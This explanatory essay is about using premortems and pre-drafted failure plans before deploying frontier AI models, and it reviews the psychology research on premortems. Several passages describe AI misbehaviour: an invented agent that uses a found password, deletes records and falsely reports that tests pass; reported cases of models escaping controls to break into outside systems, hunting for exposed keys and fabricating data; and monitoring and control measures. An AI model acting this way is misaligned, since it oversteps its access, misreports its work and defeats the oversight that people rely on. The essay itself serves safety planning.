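# Premortems and Pre-Drafted Failure Plans in Frontier AI Deployment Decisions

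## What a premortem and a failure plan are

A premortem is a planning exercise in which a team assumes that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein devised it for ordinary projects, and teams in business, engineering and government now use it. A failure plan is a response that an organisation writes before anything goes wrong. It specifies the sign that will trigger the response, the action to take, the person who decides and the deadline.

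Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, could use premortems and pre-drafted failure plans before deploying a new model. They might then foresee more of the ways the model could act against the intentions of its developers or users, and respond better to the failures that happen anyway. Predicting a failure in detail doesn't guarantee a good response, and a company can shut a model off within minutes even if it didn't foresee the failure.

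### Klein's procedure

People who know a plan's weak points often keep quiet while the plan is still easy to change. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) offers the premortem as a remedy. Patty McDermott of MITRE, a US research organisation, recalls how Klein demonstrated the problem to a class in 2022. Klein gave the audience time to read the workshop agenda, then asked for questions or comments, and nobody spoke. When Klein asked who had silently questioned the agenda, hands went up across the room. McDermott had also noticed that the order of events was odd, but had assumed Klein had a reason.

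The exercise starts with a briefing so that everyone knows the plan. The leader then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. *The Pre-Mortem*, a US National Weather Service handout based on Klein's 2003 book *The Power of Intuition*, has the leader look into a crystal ball that shows a total, embarrassing disaster but not its cause. Everyone writes down, silently and alone, every reason they can think of for the failure. The handout allows three minutes for this and McDermott allows two. The leader then goes round the room, and each person reads out one reason that nobody has given yet. The rounds continue until the lists run out.

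Then the team revises the plan, though in Klein's 2007 version the project manager does this after the session. In the handout, the team addresses the two or three most serious items first, holds another meeting about the rest, and reviews the list every three or four months to see whether any of the problems is emerging.

Declaring that the plan has already failed makes criticism safe, because nobody has to be the one who doubts it. People write down their reasons alone so that the first speaker doesn't set the subject for everyone else. McKinsey's *Premortems* describes a technology company that was planning an analytics system for an aviation programme. The project leader read out a reason first, to show that the invitation to criticise was sincere. After three rounds, the biggest worries were organisational, such as getting senior people to sign off in time. The team then ran a second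 exercise on what it could do about the items on the whiteboard.

Klein's best example concerns software for military planners of air campaigns. A team member who had sat silent through a long kickoff meeting wrote that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops people used in the field. The developers already had a faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. Klein chose this case because it went well, so it illustrates the method but doesn't measure how well premortems work in general. It shows that a premortem can draw out knowledge people are holding back, since team members already knew both the problem and the solution. It is less clear whether a premortem helps with failures that nobody in the room has encountered, which new AI models may well produce.

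### How it differs from neighbouring practices

A postmortem uses evidence from a real failure to work out what went wrong. A premortem relies on the participants' knowledge and imagination instead, but it comes early enough to change the outcome. In Klein's version, the leader asks what *did* go wrong, as if the project had already failed, whereas the leader of an ordinary critique asks what *might* go wrong.

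Worst-case analysis estimates how bad things could get and whether the organisation could bear it. In a premortem, participants look for the causes of a failure, many of which are mundane. In one session that Klein describes, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest waned when the chief executive retired.

In red-teaming, people attack a plan or a system as an adversary would. The Weather Service handout lists two drawbacks of red teams, that they consist of outsiders and that they cost too much to meet repeatedly. In AI the term usually means trying to make an actual model misbehave. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes an example from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Before OpenAI launched the model GPT-4o, more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked on successive versions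 over several months. Such testers find observed faults, which are better evidence than a premortem's guesses. But they can only attack the system they are given, while a premortem can also cover failures in the company itself, such as an alert that nobody reads over a holiday weekend.

The central mental step in a premortem is prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. It differs from hindsight bias, which *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes as the error of overrating, once an outcome is known, how predictable it was. A voter who in August 2008 gave Barack Obama a 60% chance of winning the election might say afterwards that his chance in August had been 80%. People with this bias may misremember their own forecast, come to see the event as inevitable, or believe that they personally could have foreseen it. Roese and Vohs consider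 it sensible to apply what one has learned to present and future plans, but a mistake to use it to judge someone who could not have known.

After an AI incident, hindsight bias will tend to make both critics and staff feel that it was obvious all along. A dated premortem list is one of the few things that can show whether anyone had predicted it. The bias may also affect the premortem itself. Roese and Vohs cite an argument by the psychologist Robyn Dawes that people accept that future events have many tangled causes, yet settle on one or a few when they look back. Because a premortem deliberately has people look back on an imagined failure, it could encourage explanations that are too neat. Klein's rule that every speaker must add a different reason helps counter this.

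### What a company decides when it deploys a model

Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. Release gives the model to customers or the public. In either case, someone has to decide who gets access, which tools and passwords the model can use, how long it may work unattended, and who watches it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* bases the decision on residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. If OpenAI judges that risk acceptable, it may approve the model for further development, internal use and release. Staff then document why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. A premortem would be a natural way to identify those conditions. The process covers external deployments of the models in its scope and, in some cases, internal ones.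 Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject under the oversight of a board committee.

Internal deployment can be risky even though no customer touches the model, because an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) may have access to the company's own code and systems. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the nonprofit grades AI companies, urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than after. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the commentator Zvi quotes OpenAI as saying that limited, monitored internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods brought out unwanted behaviour that the company's existing deployment tests had missed. It seems fair to read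 that as either a success for a small trial or a warning about the tests.

Outside scrutiny of internal use has only just begun. The evaluation organisation METR ran a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November 2026 OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools. The security incident took place in July, when OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their controls and broke into systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Those models were still in testing, so a review held only just before release would have come too late.

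### What a misalignment incident is

A misalignment incident is an event in which a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users in a way that causes or risks harm. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to repair a failing software test overnight. The agent has no access to the database behind the test, so it uses an employee's password that it finds in a log file, deletes the records that made the test fail, and reports in the morning that everything passes. This is a misalignment incident because nobody asked the agent to do any of that. If another employee had told the agent to use the stolen password, the event would be misuse, and if a disk had failed and wiped the records, it would be an ordinary outage.

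Real cases can look much the same. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that one model searched public code repositories for exposed access keys, tried disposable email accounts, and made up earnings data when it could not get the figures a user requested.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* explains that many of the best-known stories of misbehaving models, including those about blackmail, come from staged tests. These tests show what a model tends to do under set conditions, whereas an incident is an event that happens at a particular time and place and that someone usually has to deal with. OpenAI draws a similar distinction between misalignment incidents and "misalignment properties" of its models in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*.

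### The parts of a failure plan

A failure plan for the invented database case might look like this. The times are invented too.

| Part | What it settles | In the database case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The observable sign that starts the response | An agent uses a password that nobody issued to it |
| Action | What people do | Stop every session of that model, cancel the password, keep the logs |
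| Decision right | Who may pause, stop or restart | The engineer on call may stop the model alone; only the head of safety may restart it |
| Deadline | By when | Stop within 15 minutes; decide on a restart within two days |
| Drafted public statement | What the company will tell outsiders | A text with blanks for what happened, whom it affected, what remains unknown and when the next update will come |

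A good trigger leaves little room for dispute about whether it has been met. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) bases its trigger on a safety case that the developer writes before public deployment. Any event that weakens a claim in the safety case counts as an incident. If-then commitments, in which a company promises stated safeguards once a model reaches a stated capability, also have triggers, but these depend on what a model can do rather than what it has just done. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds firm promises to withhold deployment in the companies' policies, but no explicit trigger or response for a model that copies itself out of the company's control and then fails to improve itself.

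The right action depends on the failure. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends automatic circuit-breakers, set up in advance, for accidents, and gradually escalating containment when the system works against its operators. People also need the means to act. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) assesses whether a company can return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. It also checks for a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and a live drill in the past year.

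OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, sets deadlines for telling the public, which are easy to confuse with deadlines for stopping a model. Fried and Sabin give them as six business days for a case that is ready to disclose, 12 for one that needs a minor investigation, and longer for complex cases. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a short deadline makes a report unreliable if the report requires a finished investigation. A pre-drafted statement with blanks for what is still unknown partly avoids this problem, because the company can publish what it knows and add the cause later.

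The Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also believes that organisations with written playbooks and rehearsed escalation respond better than those that improvise. That is plausible, but the Forum cites no data for it.

### The chain from exercise to outcome

A premortem and a failure plan can together limit the harm from an incident only if five things go right in order. Each needs a different kind of evidence.

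1. People name more possible failures than they otherwise would. Controlled experiments can test this by giving groups different instructions and counting the reasons. Klein relies on a 1989 study of prospective hindsight which, as Collins, in *The premortem*, points out, counted reasons without assessing their quality.
2. The right failures are among them. Here somebody has to compare the list with what later happened, or give participants a historical case and hold back the ending. Collins describes an experiment of the latter kind, by Gallop and Bischoff in 2016, in which a panel checked teams' lists against the risks in a real case.
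3. The plan changes. The evidence lies in versions of the plan from before and after the exercise. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams that named 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies on average. Excessive complexity was among the main worries, yet few teams scaled back their designs.
4. Somebody notices the warning sign. Monitoring records and accident investigations bear on this. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, a flag means only that an agent's actions need review, and the monitoring can both miss problems and flag legitimate work.
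5. People carry out the response. Drills, experiments with pre-written responses and the history of real emergencies all count here. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes current responses to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised, and proposes exercises to clarify who has the authority to decide.

Such a chain can fail often even when each link is fairly reliable. If each of the five links holds with probability 0.8, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain holds with probability $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. The 0.8 is made up, but the arithmetic is a reason to be cautious about strong results on the first link, which is also the easiest to study in a laboratory.

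If the team changes the deployment plan so that the failure cannot occur, nobody needs to notice a sign of it or respond to it. A failure plan can work without the premortem if it has a broad trigger, such as any use of a password that nobody issued, which can catch a failure that no one imagined.

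## Experiments on imagining that a plan has failed

### Where the 30% figure comes from

In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published an experiment on how people explain events, the only study Klein cites in the 2007 article on premortems. According to Collins, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen.

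Klein's article states the finding more strongly. Klein writes that imagining an event has already occurred improves the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. But the researchers counted reasons without checking their quality, so their result can't support the word "correctly". To support it, they would have had to compare the reasons with the causes of something that really happened.

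The 1989 result is compatible with different changes in the number of real dangers a team finds. Suppose a team would normally list ten reasons a launch could go wrong, four of which describe real dangers, and a list 30% longer has thirteen. If the three extra reasons are padding, the team still has four real dangers and more items to check. If the extra reasons are as good as the others, the number of real dangers also rises by 30%, to about five, and Klein's version is right. If they are the awkward points that people had been keeping to themselves, all three could be real, a rise of 75%.

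Premortems became popular, but research on them remained scarce. In a business-school project, *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, Dickinson (2018) got 278,000 Google results for premortems in March 2018, but found that just five studies made up most of the empirical work since Klein's article.

### Looking back, certainty and failure

Someone who imagines that a plan has already failed looks back from a later date and also treats the failure as certain. Either change can occur without the other. A person can look back on yesterday's job interview without knowing the result, or look ahead to the first frost of winter with no doubt that it will come. To separate the two effects, an experiment needs four groups, one for each combination of past or future event and certain or uncertain event. If certainty produces the extra reasons, both groups explaining an event they are told is certain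 should write longer lists, whereas if looking back produces them, both groups explaining a past event should.

Later accounts of the 1989 study emphasize different parts of it. Collins emphasizes certainty, contrasting an event that may occur with one that has occurred "with certainty". Soll, Milkman and Payne (2015), in *A User's Guide to Debiasing*, emphasize looking back from the future. In their example, someone buying a house in 2015 imagines being in 2035 and asks why the house is now worth less than it cost. They cite the 1989 paper for the idea that people looking back on a failure, even an imaginary one, notice causes that don't come to mind when they look ahead. They write that the exercise should "in principle" dampen excessive optimism, but that it needs more research.

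How a company should run a premortem depends on why the exercise works. If it works because people treat the failure as certain, the imagined date hardly matters, but the leader has to stop the group from drifting back into talk of what might happen. If it works because people look back on the failure, the leader should spend longer setting the scene, giving a date and describing how things stand by then.

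Some evidence suggests that working backward from an end point can help even when the imagined outcome is success. *Backward planning* reports four experiments in which people planned a task backward from the finished goal, forward from the present, or in any order they liked. Those who planned backward predicted that they would need more time, and in the fourth experiment their predictions were also less biased. The experiments measured predicted completion times, so they provide little evidence about how many causes of failure people would find.

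Whether people imagine that a plan failed or succeeded affects their confidence in it. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) asked 53 students to imagine an email from their university's IT department about a possible security breach, which gave them five days to change their password or lose network access. One group assumed that this plan had failed completely and wrote down why. Another assumed complete success (a "promortem"), and a third did an unrelated task. All the students rated their confidence in the plan from 0 to 100 before and after the exercise. Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other two (p = .024), with a reported effect of about four-fifths of a standard deviation (d = 0.81). Only the premortem group differed from the group that did the unrelated task.

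Looking back on a settled outcome doesn't lower confidence by itself. The effect seems to depend on what people produce while they look back. Working backward through the steps of a task may remind them of steps they had forgotten, whereas listing reasons for a success gives them arguments that the plan is good.

### Confidence falls and then recovers

The most cited test of premortems against other ways of criticising a plan is *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010). The researchers gave 178 university students a plan for responding to an outbreak of H1N1 influenza and divided them among five conditions, with about 36 students in each if the split was even. Dickinson lists the conditions as a premortem, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, a critique, and a control.

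According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as either the pros-and-cons list or the cons-only list. The cons-only comparison is more informative because those students also looked for weaknesses, but without assuming that the plan had already failed. Veinott and colleagues attribute the drop to this assumed certainty of failure combined with attention to the reasons for it.

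Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Dickinson describes this experiment as showing that premortems reduce *over*confidence, but the students were rating a plan on paper, with no outcome to show how well it would have worked. Suppose a deployment team puts the chance of a launch without incident at 90%, and a premortem brings that down to 70%. This corrects a serious error if the true chance is 70%, but if it is 95%, the team was nearly right before and is now far too pessimistic. An experiment that records only the drop in confidence can't distinguish these cases.

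The students then wrote down solutions, and their confidence rose again. Collins reports that it rose most in the premortem condition, perhaps partly because that group's confidence had fallen furthest. It is reasonable to feel better about a plan after fixing it, but these students had only written their fixes down. If a company lists remedies in a premortem and approves the launch in the same meeting, it decides after confidence has recovered but before the plan has changed. It would be safer to decide after somebody has carried out the remedies, or at least established which of them will happen before the launch.

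### How a long list can backfire

Confidence also depends on how hard it is to think of reasons. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, studied 227 introductory psychology students who had a real exam coming up. Some listed three things that might lead them to do well, or three that might lead them to do badly. Others were asked to list twelve, and the rest listed nothing. Those asked for twelve managed 9.9 on average and rated the difficulty at 9.1 on an 11-point scale, compared with 4.0 for those asked for three.

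The researchers expected students to draw a conclusion from the effort of listing ways to fail. A student who struggles to think of a tenth may decide that failure isn't very likely. As predicted, students who had listed up to twelve ways to fail rated their chance of success at 8.0 on average a few minutes before the exam, compared with 7.0 for students who had listed nothing. Their ratings were close to the 8.2 average of students who had listed three ways to succeed.

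Twenty-eight days before the exam, Sanna and Schwarz also asked students when they would finish studying and how much time they would spend on it, and combined the answers into one score in days. Other students reported on their actual studying just before the exam, which gives a rough check on the predictions.

| What students listed 28 days before the exam | Predicted score (days) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.4 |
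| Three ways to succeed | 4.7 |
| Twelve ways to fail | 4.5 |
| Twelve ways to succeed | 1.4 |
| Three ways to fail | 1.1 |
| *What other students reported just before the exam* | *0.3* |

Listing three ways to fail brought students' predictions most of the way to what actually happened, but listing twelve had no such effect. This wasn't a test of premortems, since the students listed things that *may* lead to failure before the exam and nobody told them they had already failed. But in Klein's procedure, people also list as many reasons as they can think of. A safety team that struggles to think of a fortieth way its model could fail might therefore feel safer than it did before the exercise.

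Spending an afternoon listing reasons might still be worthwhile, because the fortieth reason could be the one that matters. To keep the difficulty of finding more reasons from affecting people's judgment of the risk, a company could, for example, ask them to rate it after the first few minutes of writing, when reasons still come easily, and then continue collecting reasons. The short time limits in many versions of the exercise may have a similar effect by accident.

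### Premortems by working professionals

Gallop's experiment in *How to Catch a Black Swan* (2017) comes closer to engineers reviewing a system than the study of students reviewing a flu plan does. The participants were 101 experienced programme managers and engineers from government and the defence industry. Dickinson reports that 51 used a premortem and 50 used brainstorming.

Participants worked in randomly assigned teams of four to six. After training in one of the two techniques, each team received the same project of adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes to the plan. Observers recorded how often people offered a new risk, built on someone else's idea, brought in a different perspective or criticised an idea. Participants then rated how well their team had worked together.

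A panel of senior faculty members judged the quality of the work without knowing which technique each team had used. According to Collins, they scored each risk for creativity and plausibility, and it counted as a "quality" risk only if it scored above 70 on both. Changes to the plan had to score above 70 for both creativity and usefulness. The 1989 study lacked this kind of assessment. Premortem teams produced significantly more quality risks and better changes to the plan, and they identified more of the surprises in the historical case behind the scenario.

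Gallop reports that the premortem was superior in "three of the hypothesis tests", presumably these three results. The experiment had 51 participants, but each team of four to six handed in a single list, so the comparison of lists is between only nine to twelve teams. With so few teams on each side, one or two unusually good ones could change the result considerably.

Dickinson summarises an experiment that Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa published in 2009 with 111 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. Auditors who used a premortem identified more fraud risks, and better ones, than those who brainstormed. Fraud is an encouraging comparison for AI misalignment, because auditors have to imagine someone hiding what they are doing, and a misaligned model might also hide what it is doing. But auditors know from long experience what fraud looks like, while developers have no similar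 past cases to draw on for a new model.

Ordinary brainstorming may also be too weak a comparison. Under Klein's rules, people write alone first and then take turns, while in ordinary brainstorming they talk from the start. Keysor and colleagues cite a 1991 meta-analysis which found that groups brainstorming together produce fewer unique ideas than people working individually. Some of the premortem's advantage could therefore come from having people write alone first. A better control group would also write alone and take turns, but would be asked what *might* go wrong.

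Veinott and colleagues' result with the cons-only list is some evidence that imagining the disaster matters too, at least for confidence. If it didn't, companies should still use the rest of the procedure, but they could leave out that step.

Soll and colleagues describe a study by Bond, Carlson and Keeney that helps to explain why pooling separate lists is useful. MBA students listed what they wanted from a summer internship, then saw a master list that other people had helped to write. The average student ticked 15 objectives on the master list, but had thought of only about half of them unprompted. When the researchers asked a later group why they had missed so many, about half said they had concentrated on one category and neglected the rest. Similarly, a security engineer asked to explain a failed launch may list mostly break-ins, while someone from customer support lists cases where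 users trusted the model too much.

### Alone or in a group

Keysor and colleagues tested whether premortems work differently in groups. In their second experiment, 43 students did a premortem, some alone and some with group discussion when writing their reasons and solutions. The researchers expected groups to lose more confidence than individuals. They found no significant difference in confidence or in how well people thought they understood the plan, and concluded that working in groups had at least done no harm.

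A sample of 43 people is too small to support that conclusion. If the two conditions were about equal in size, a difference would have to be nearly 0.9 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is larger than the effect of the premortem itself in their first experiment, so the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either condition. The reported statistics are also inconsistent. An F value of 0.85 would give a p-value of about .36, while the reported .772 fits an F of 0.085, so a zero is probably missing. The difference is not significant with either F value.

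Researchers at Michigan Technological University tested this more directly in two experiments comparing premortems with a worst-case exercise. In the first, 72 people from university organisations each evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task. The premortem produced no more reasons or solutions than the worst-case exercise. In the second, 82 people evaluated a complex plan that was new to them, either alone or in face-to-face groups. They gave more reasons with the premortem than with the worst-case exercise, and groups found more solutions than individuals.

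The null result and the positive result are hard to compare because the task, the plan and the setting all differed. Perhaps a premortem helps most when people don't know the plan well, because people who made the plan already have worries about it that any prompt will bring out. If so, premortems would be less useful to AI companies when the people who run one on a model are the people who built it, as would often be the case. Companies would then have a reason to invite a few colleagues from other teams.

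In both experiments, the two exercises led people to different kinds of reasons, even in the experiment where both produced about the same number. Counting reasons doesn't reveal this difference, because two teams can each list fifteen risks and have only five in common. A company that can spare another half hour may gain more from running both exercises than from deciding which is better.

### From reasons to action

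Most of these experiments end when participants finish writing. In *Premortem light* (2016), however, 48 officer cadets at Michigan Tech completed six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team did a shortened premortem before half of the challenges and planned in its usual way before the rest. With the premortem, teams made better plans and significantly fewer errors, were less likely to fixate on one approach, and took no longer overall.

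The experiment's final version appears to be one with 52 cadets. Teams committed fewer fouls and showed less fixation when they imagined that their plan had failed than when they planned as usual, with no change in the time spent on planning and execution. Comparing each team with itself is sensible for such a small group, because a strong team can't end up on only one side of the comparison. If cadets also imagined failure in the challenges where they were meant to plan as usual, the real effect would be larger than the measured one.

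Cadets on a field course carry out their own plan within minutes of making it and see their mistakes at once. Staff at an AI company who imagine a failure may have to persuade another department to change the product, and it may take months to find out whether the change helped.

Premortems again seem to have led people to act in a longer study. Dickinson describes a 2017 study by Luth, Flinchbaugh and Crawford of 187 undergraduates in six classes. Students who did premortems became better at taking one another's perspective, both early on and throughout the semester, and their teams took steps to improve their results.

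Almost any structured conversation before a task might help, so it is unclear how much of this requires imagining a failure. Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling upcoming projects*, tested an exercise they call an event preview on 119 teams of three, who had to solve as many puzzles as they could in a fixed time. In the preview, the team agrees what success would look like, rather than imagining failure, discusses what could help or hinder, and settles on a plan of action. The results suggested that teams that did the preview performed and communicated better than teams that did no exercise. A premortem that beats doing nothing may therefore owe much of its success to people talking before they started.

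The timing of a premortem may also matter. Dickinson draws on Connie Gersick's 1988 field study of eight project teams. The teams fell into a routine at their first meeting and kept to it until about halfway to the deadline, when they abruptly changed course and then became hard to influence again. Dickinson therefore proposes a second premortem at the midpoint, a "midmortem". So far the only support for this is comments from 14 executive MBA students. But if Gersick's pattern holds for teams that build AI models, a premortem in the week before release would come when hardly anyone is still willing to change the plan.

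Few of the ten game-development teams studied by Roose and colleagues simplified their designs, even though they did their premortems near the start of a year-long project. Because all ten teams did the exercise, we can't tell what similar teams would have done without it.

### When people blame outside causes

The largest set of experiments by far is also the least favorable to premortems. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in total. (Preregistering a study means recording its design and hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result later.) In the first study, 937 people predicted the results of basketball playoffs, and in the second, 708 made predictions about fantasy football. In the third, 615 people set themselves a health goal. The 85 people in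 the pilot tried to solve anagrams. In every study except the one on health, the researchers paid people according to how well they did.

Participants made a prediction or set a goal, then gave at least two reasons for an imagined outcome. The outcome was a failure in the premortem condition and a success in what the researchers call a preparade. A third condition didn't specify whether the outcome was good or bad, and a control group skipped the exercise. Each study used three of these four conditions. Participants could then try to improve their results, for example by doing research or revising their prediction, and rated how well they expected to do.

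As in the smaller experiments, the premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. People who imagined failing also blamed the failure more on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less on their own skill and effort. They were no more likely than other participants to try to prevent it.

Failures often have outside causes. Someone who predicts a basketball game has no influence over the players, so it would be odd to blame a wrong prediction on lack of effort alone. The comparison with people who imagined success at the same task suggests a bias, because luck can make a prediction come true as well as fail and should therefore appear about as often in both sets of reasons. Psychologists call the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on circumstances self-serving attribution.

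A company's staff might show the same bias when they imagine that their new AI agent has caused a disaster. They might list attackers who tricked the agent with hidden instructions, a customer who gave it far too much access, and users who ignored the warnings. All of these happen, but by definition a misalignment incident needs no attacker or careless user. In the invented example of the agent that finds a password in a log file and deletes a database, the causes lie with the company. Perhaps its training rewarded the model for making tests pass by any means, or the engineer on duty had muted an alert that went off too often.

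The two kinds of explanation lead to different precautions. A team that blames attackers and users will ask for better filters, stricter terms of use and faster bans, but none of these would stop the agent with the password. To stop it, the company would have to change how it trains the model, restrict what the agent can reach, or delay the launch. These measures are also the most expensive, which gives staff a further motive to blame attackers and users instead.

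"The model deceived us" sounds like a confession, but it can work as an excuse if staff come to think of the model as an outsider who let them down. The company chose the training data and the rewards, and decided what the model had access to. In a premortem, staff should start from "the model lied" and look for its causes.

A bias towards outside causes mainly harms prevention, because people who think a failure is beyond their control have little reason to change what they do control. It does less damage to a failure plan, since people can plan for things they can't prevent, such as rain. A plan to cut off any agent that uses a password it wasn't issued works whether an attacker directed the agent or it acted on its own.

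The main studies found that people took no more action, and with several hundred people in each, a large effect would probably have shown up. But the participants were working alone on private goals, and nobody required them to change anything. Gallop's teams had to recommend changes to the torpedo plan as part of the exercise, and those that did a premortem recommended better ones. A premortem may improve the changes people make when asked for them, but do little to make people act unprompted. If so, the worst arrangement for a company is a premortem that ends with a list of possible causes of failure, because staff would leave more worried than before and still release the same product.

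The experiments also don't show how people would assign blame in a group. If someone blamed hackers, a colleague might reply that they got in only because the team had left the system insecure. But blaming one's own department is more embarrassing in front of the boss than on an anonymous web form, so everyone may be happy to agree on hackers. A leader could counter this by asking, for each outside cause, what the company did that allowed it to do harm. That seems sensible, but Gandhi and colleagues didn't test it.

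### Rare failures and real stakes

Researchers study lists and confidence partly because the outcome that matters most is so hard to study. Suppose that one deployment in a hundred leads to a serious incident, and that premortems cut this to one in two hundred. The number of deployments an experiment would need in each group, with and without premortems, is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

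where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two incident rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With $p_1 = 0.01$ and $p_2 = 0.005$, this comes to about 4,700 deployments in each group. Even if incidents were ten times as common, it would take more than 400. No company releases frontier models in such numbers. Halving the rate of serious incidents would be an enormous success, and no experiment on real launches would be likely to detect it.

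Companies could test premortems by counting events more frequent than disasters. An AI company makes many small decisions about internal use, such as giving an agent a new tool or letting it run overnight, and could randomly choose which ones begin with a premortem. It could then compare how often staff tightened the agent's permissions, or how often monitoring later caught the agent doing something nobody had asked for. Minor violations may have different causes from disasters, but they happen within the company itself and often enough to count.

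Real stakes are harder to reproduce, and they could make a premortem either more or less effective. Klein designed the premortem for people who know about a problem and are afraid to mention it. A student reading a flu plan has no boss in the room and probably no private knowledge of the plan's defects, so experiments with students don't test whether a premortem gets people to share what they have been holding back. In a company where engineers have been keeping quiet about a real flaw, a premortem could help far more than these studies suggest. But the students also had nothing to lose by admitting that the plan was bad. An engineer who says the same a week before a launch may be asking colleagues to give up months of work and the company to let a competitor go first.

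## Tests of whether foresight exercises find the failures that later happen

A long list of possible failures is useful only if it includes the ones that later happen. Gallop's torpedo experiment tested this with a historical case. Tests that compare premortems with an organisation's own incidents are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from hospitals, where staff use related but more formal methods and also record what goes wrong.

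Researchers can compare a team's list of predicted failures with recorded incidents to see what share of the incidents the team foresaw. They can also ask a second team to analyse the same system with a different method. If the two teams' lists differ a lot, at least one is incomplete. Comparing the lists doesn't require any incidents, so it is useful where serious failures are rare.

### Lists checked against recorded incidents

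Most of the hospital studies concern failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which aerospace and car manufacturers also use. A team maps the steps of a process and asks how each step could fail, why, and with what effect. In a premortem, people instead assume the whole plan has failed and can name any cause.

In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) compared lists of possible failures drawn up by two teams at English teaching hospitals with incident reports from the previous three years. The lists covered prescribing, giving and monitoring two antibiotics. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59%) were of a kind the teams had listed. With so few incidents, the 95% confidence interval is about 39% to 77%. Seven of the nine missed incidents were omitted doses, the most common problem in the incident database. These incidents had already happened in the teams'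 own hospitals, so this was an easier test than predicting new ones.

*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) reports a similar result for lung radiotherapy at a British cancer centre. Seven oncologists, physicists and radiographers listed 36 possible failures, which took them about 30 hours between them. The list covered 25 (66%) of the 38 incidents that staff had reported over two years. Six of the 13 missed incidents were delays, three were problems with appointment times, and two were scans that nobody did when they were due. In one of the other two, a patient wasn't told that the aim of the treatment had changed, and in the last, a rare technical fault produced a treatment plan that the machine couldn't deliver.

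In both studies, most of the missed failures were steps that happened late or not at all. Someone who asks how each step of a process could go wrong may assume that the step will happen. At an AI company, the equivalent might be a safety test that nobody ran on the final version of a model. People in a premortem might notice such gaps more easily because they aren't following a diagram, but neither study included a premortem.

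*Incident Learning and Failure-Mode-and-Effects-Analysis Guided Safety Initiatives in Radiation Medicine* cites another study in which 42% of reported incidents were missing from the institution's own analysis. The share that teams missed was between 34% and 42% in all three cases.

These percentages depend on which incidents get recorded. Staff don't report every incident, and a failure that a team foresees and prevents never appears in later reports. A team that prevented everything on its list would seem to have foreseen nothing, because the only incidents left would be the ones it had missed. A fair test of a premortem would therefore also count near misses and the changes people made because of the list.

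Incident reports can also extend a list of possible failures after the exercise is over. In *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, staff linked their reporting system to an existing analysis for more than 15 months, and the reports helped them identify 16 more ways the process could fail. An AI company that files its premortem list away after launch can't extend it this way.

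### Two methods in the same clinic

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) compared two methods in a London service where pharmacists manage patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Patients need regular blood tests so that the pharmacist can adjust the dose.

One group used HFMEA, a version of FMEA adapted for healthcare. They went through each step of the service, asked how it could fail, and rated each failure from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for severity. They then used a decision tree to choose which failures to analyse further. The other group used the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), a guided form of brainstorming. At each step the facilitators asked, for example, what would happen if nobody obtained the list of patients, and the group ranked the resulting risks by severity. SWIFT is quick and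 conversational, like a premortem, but its participants consider what might happen rather than explain a failure they assume has happened.

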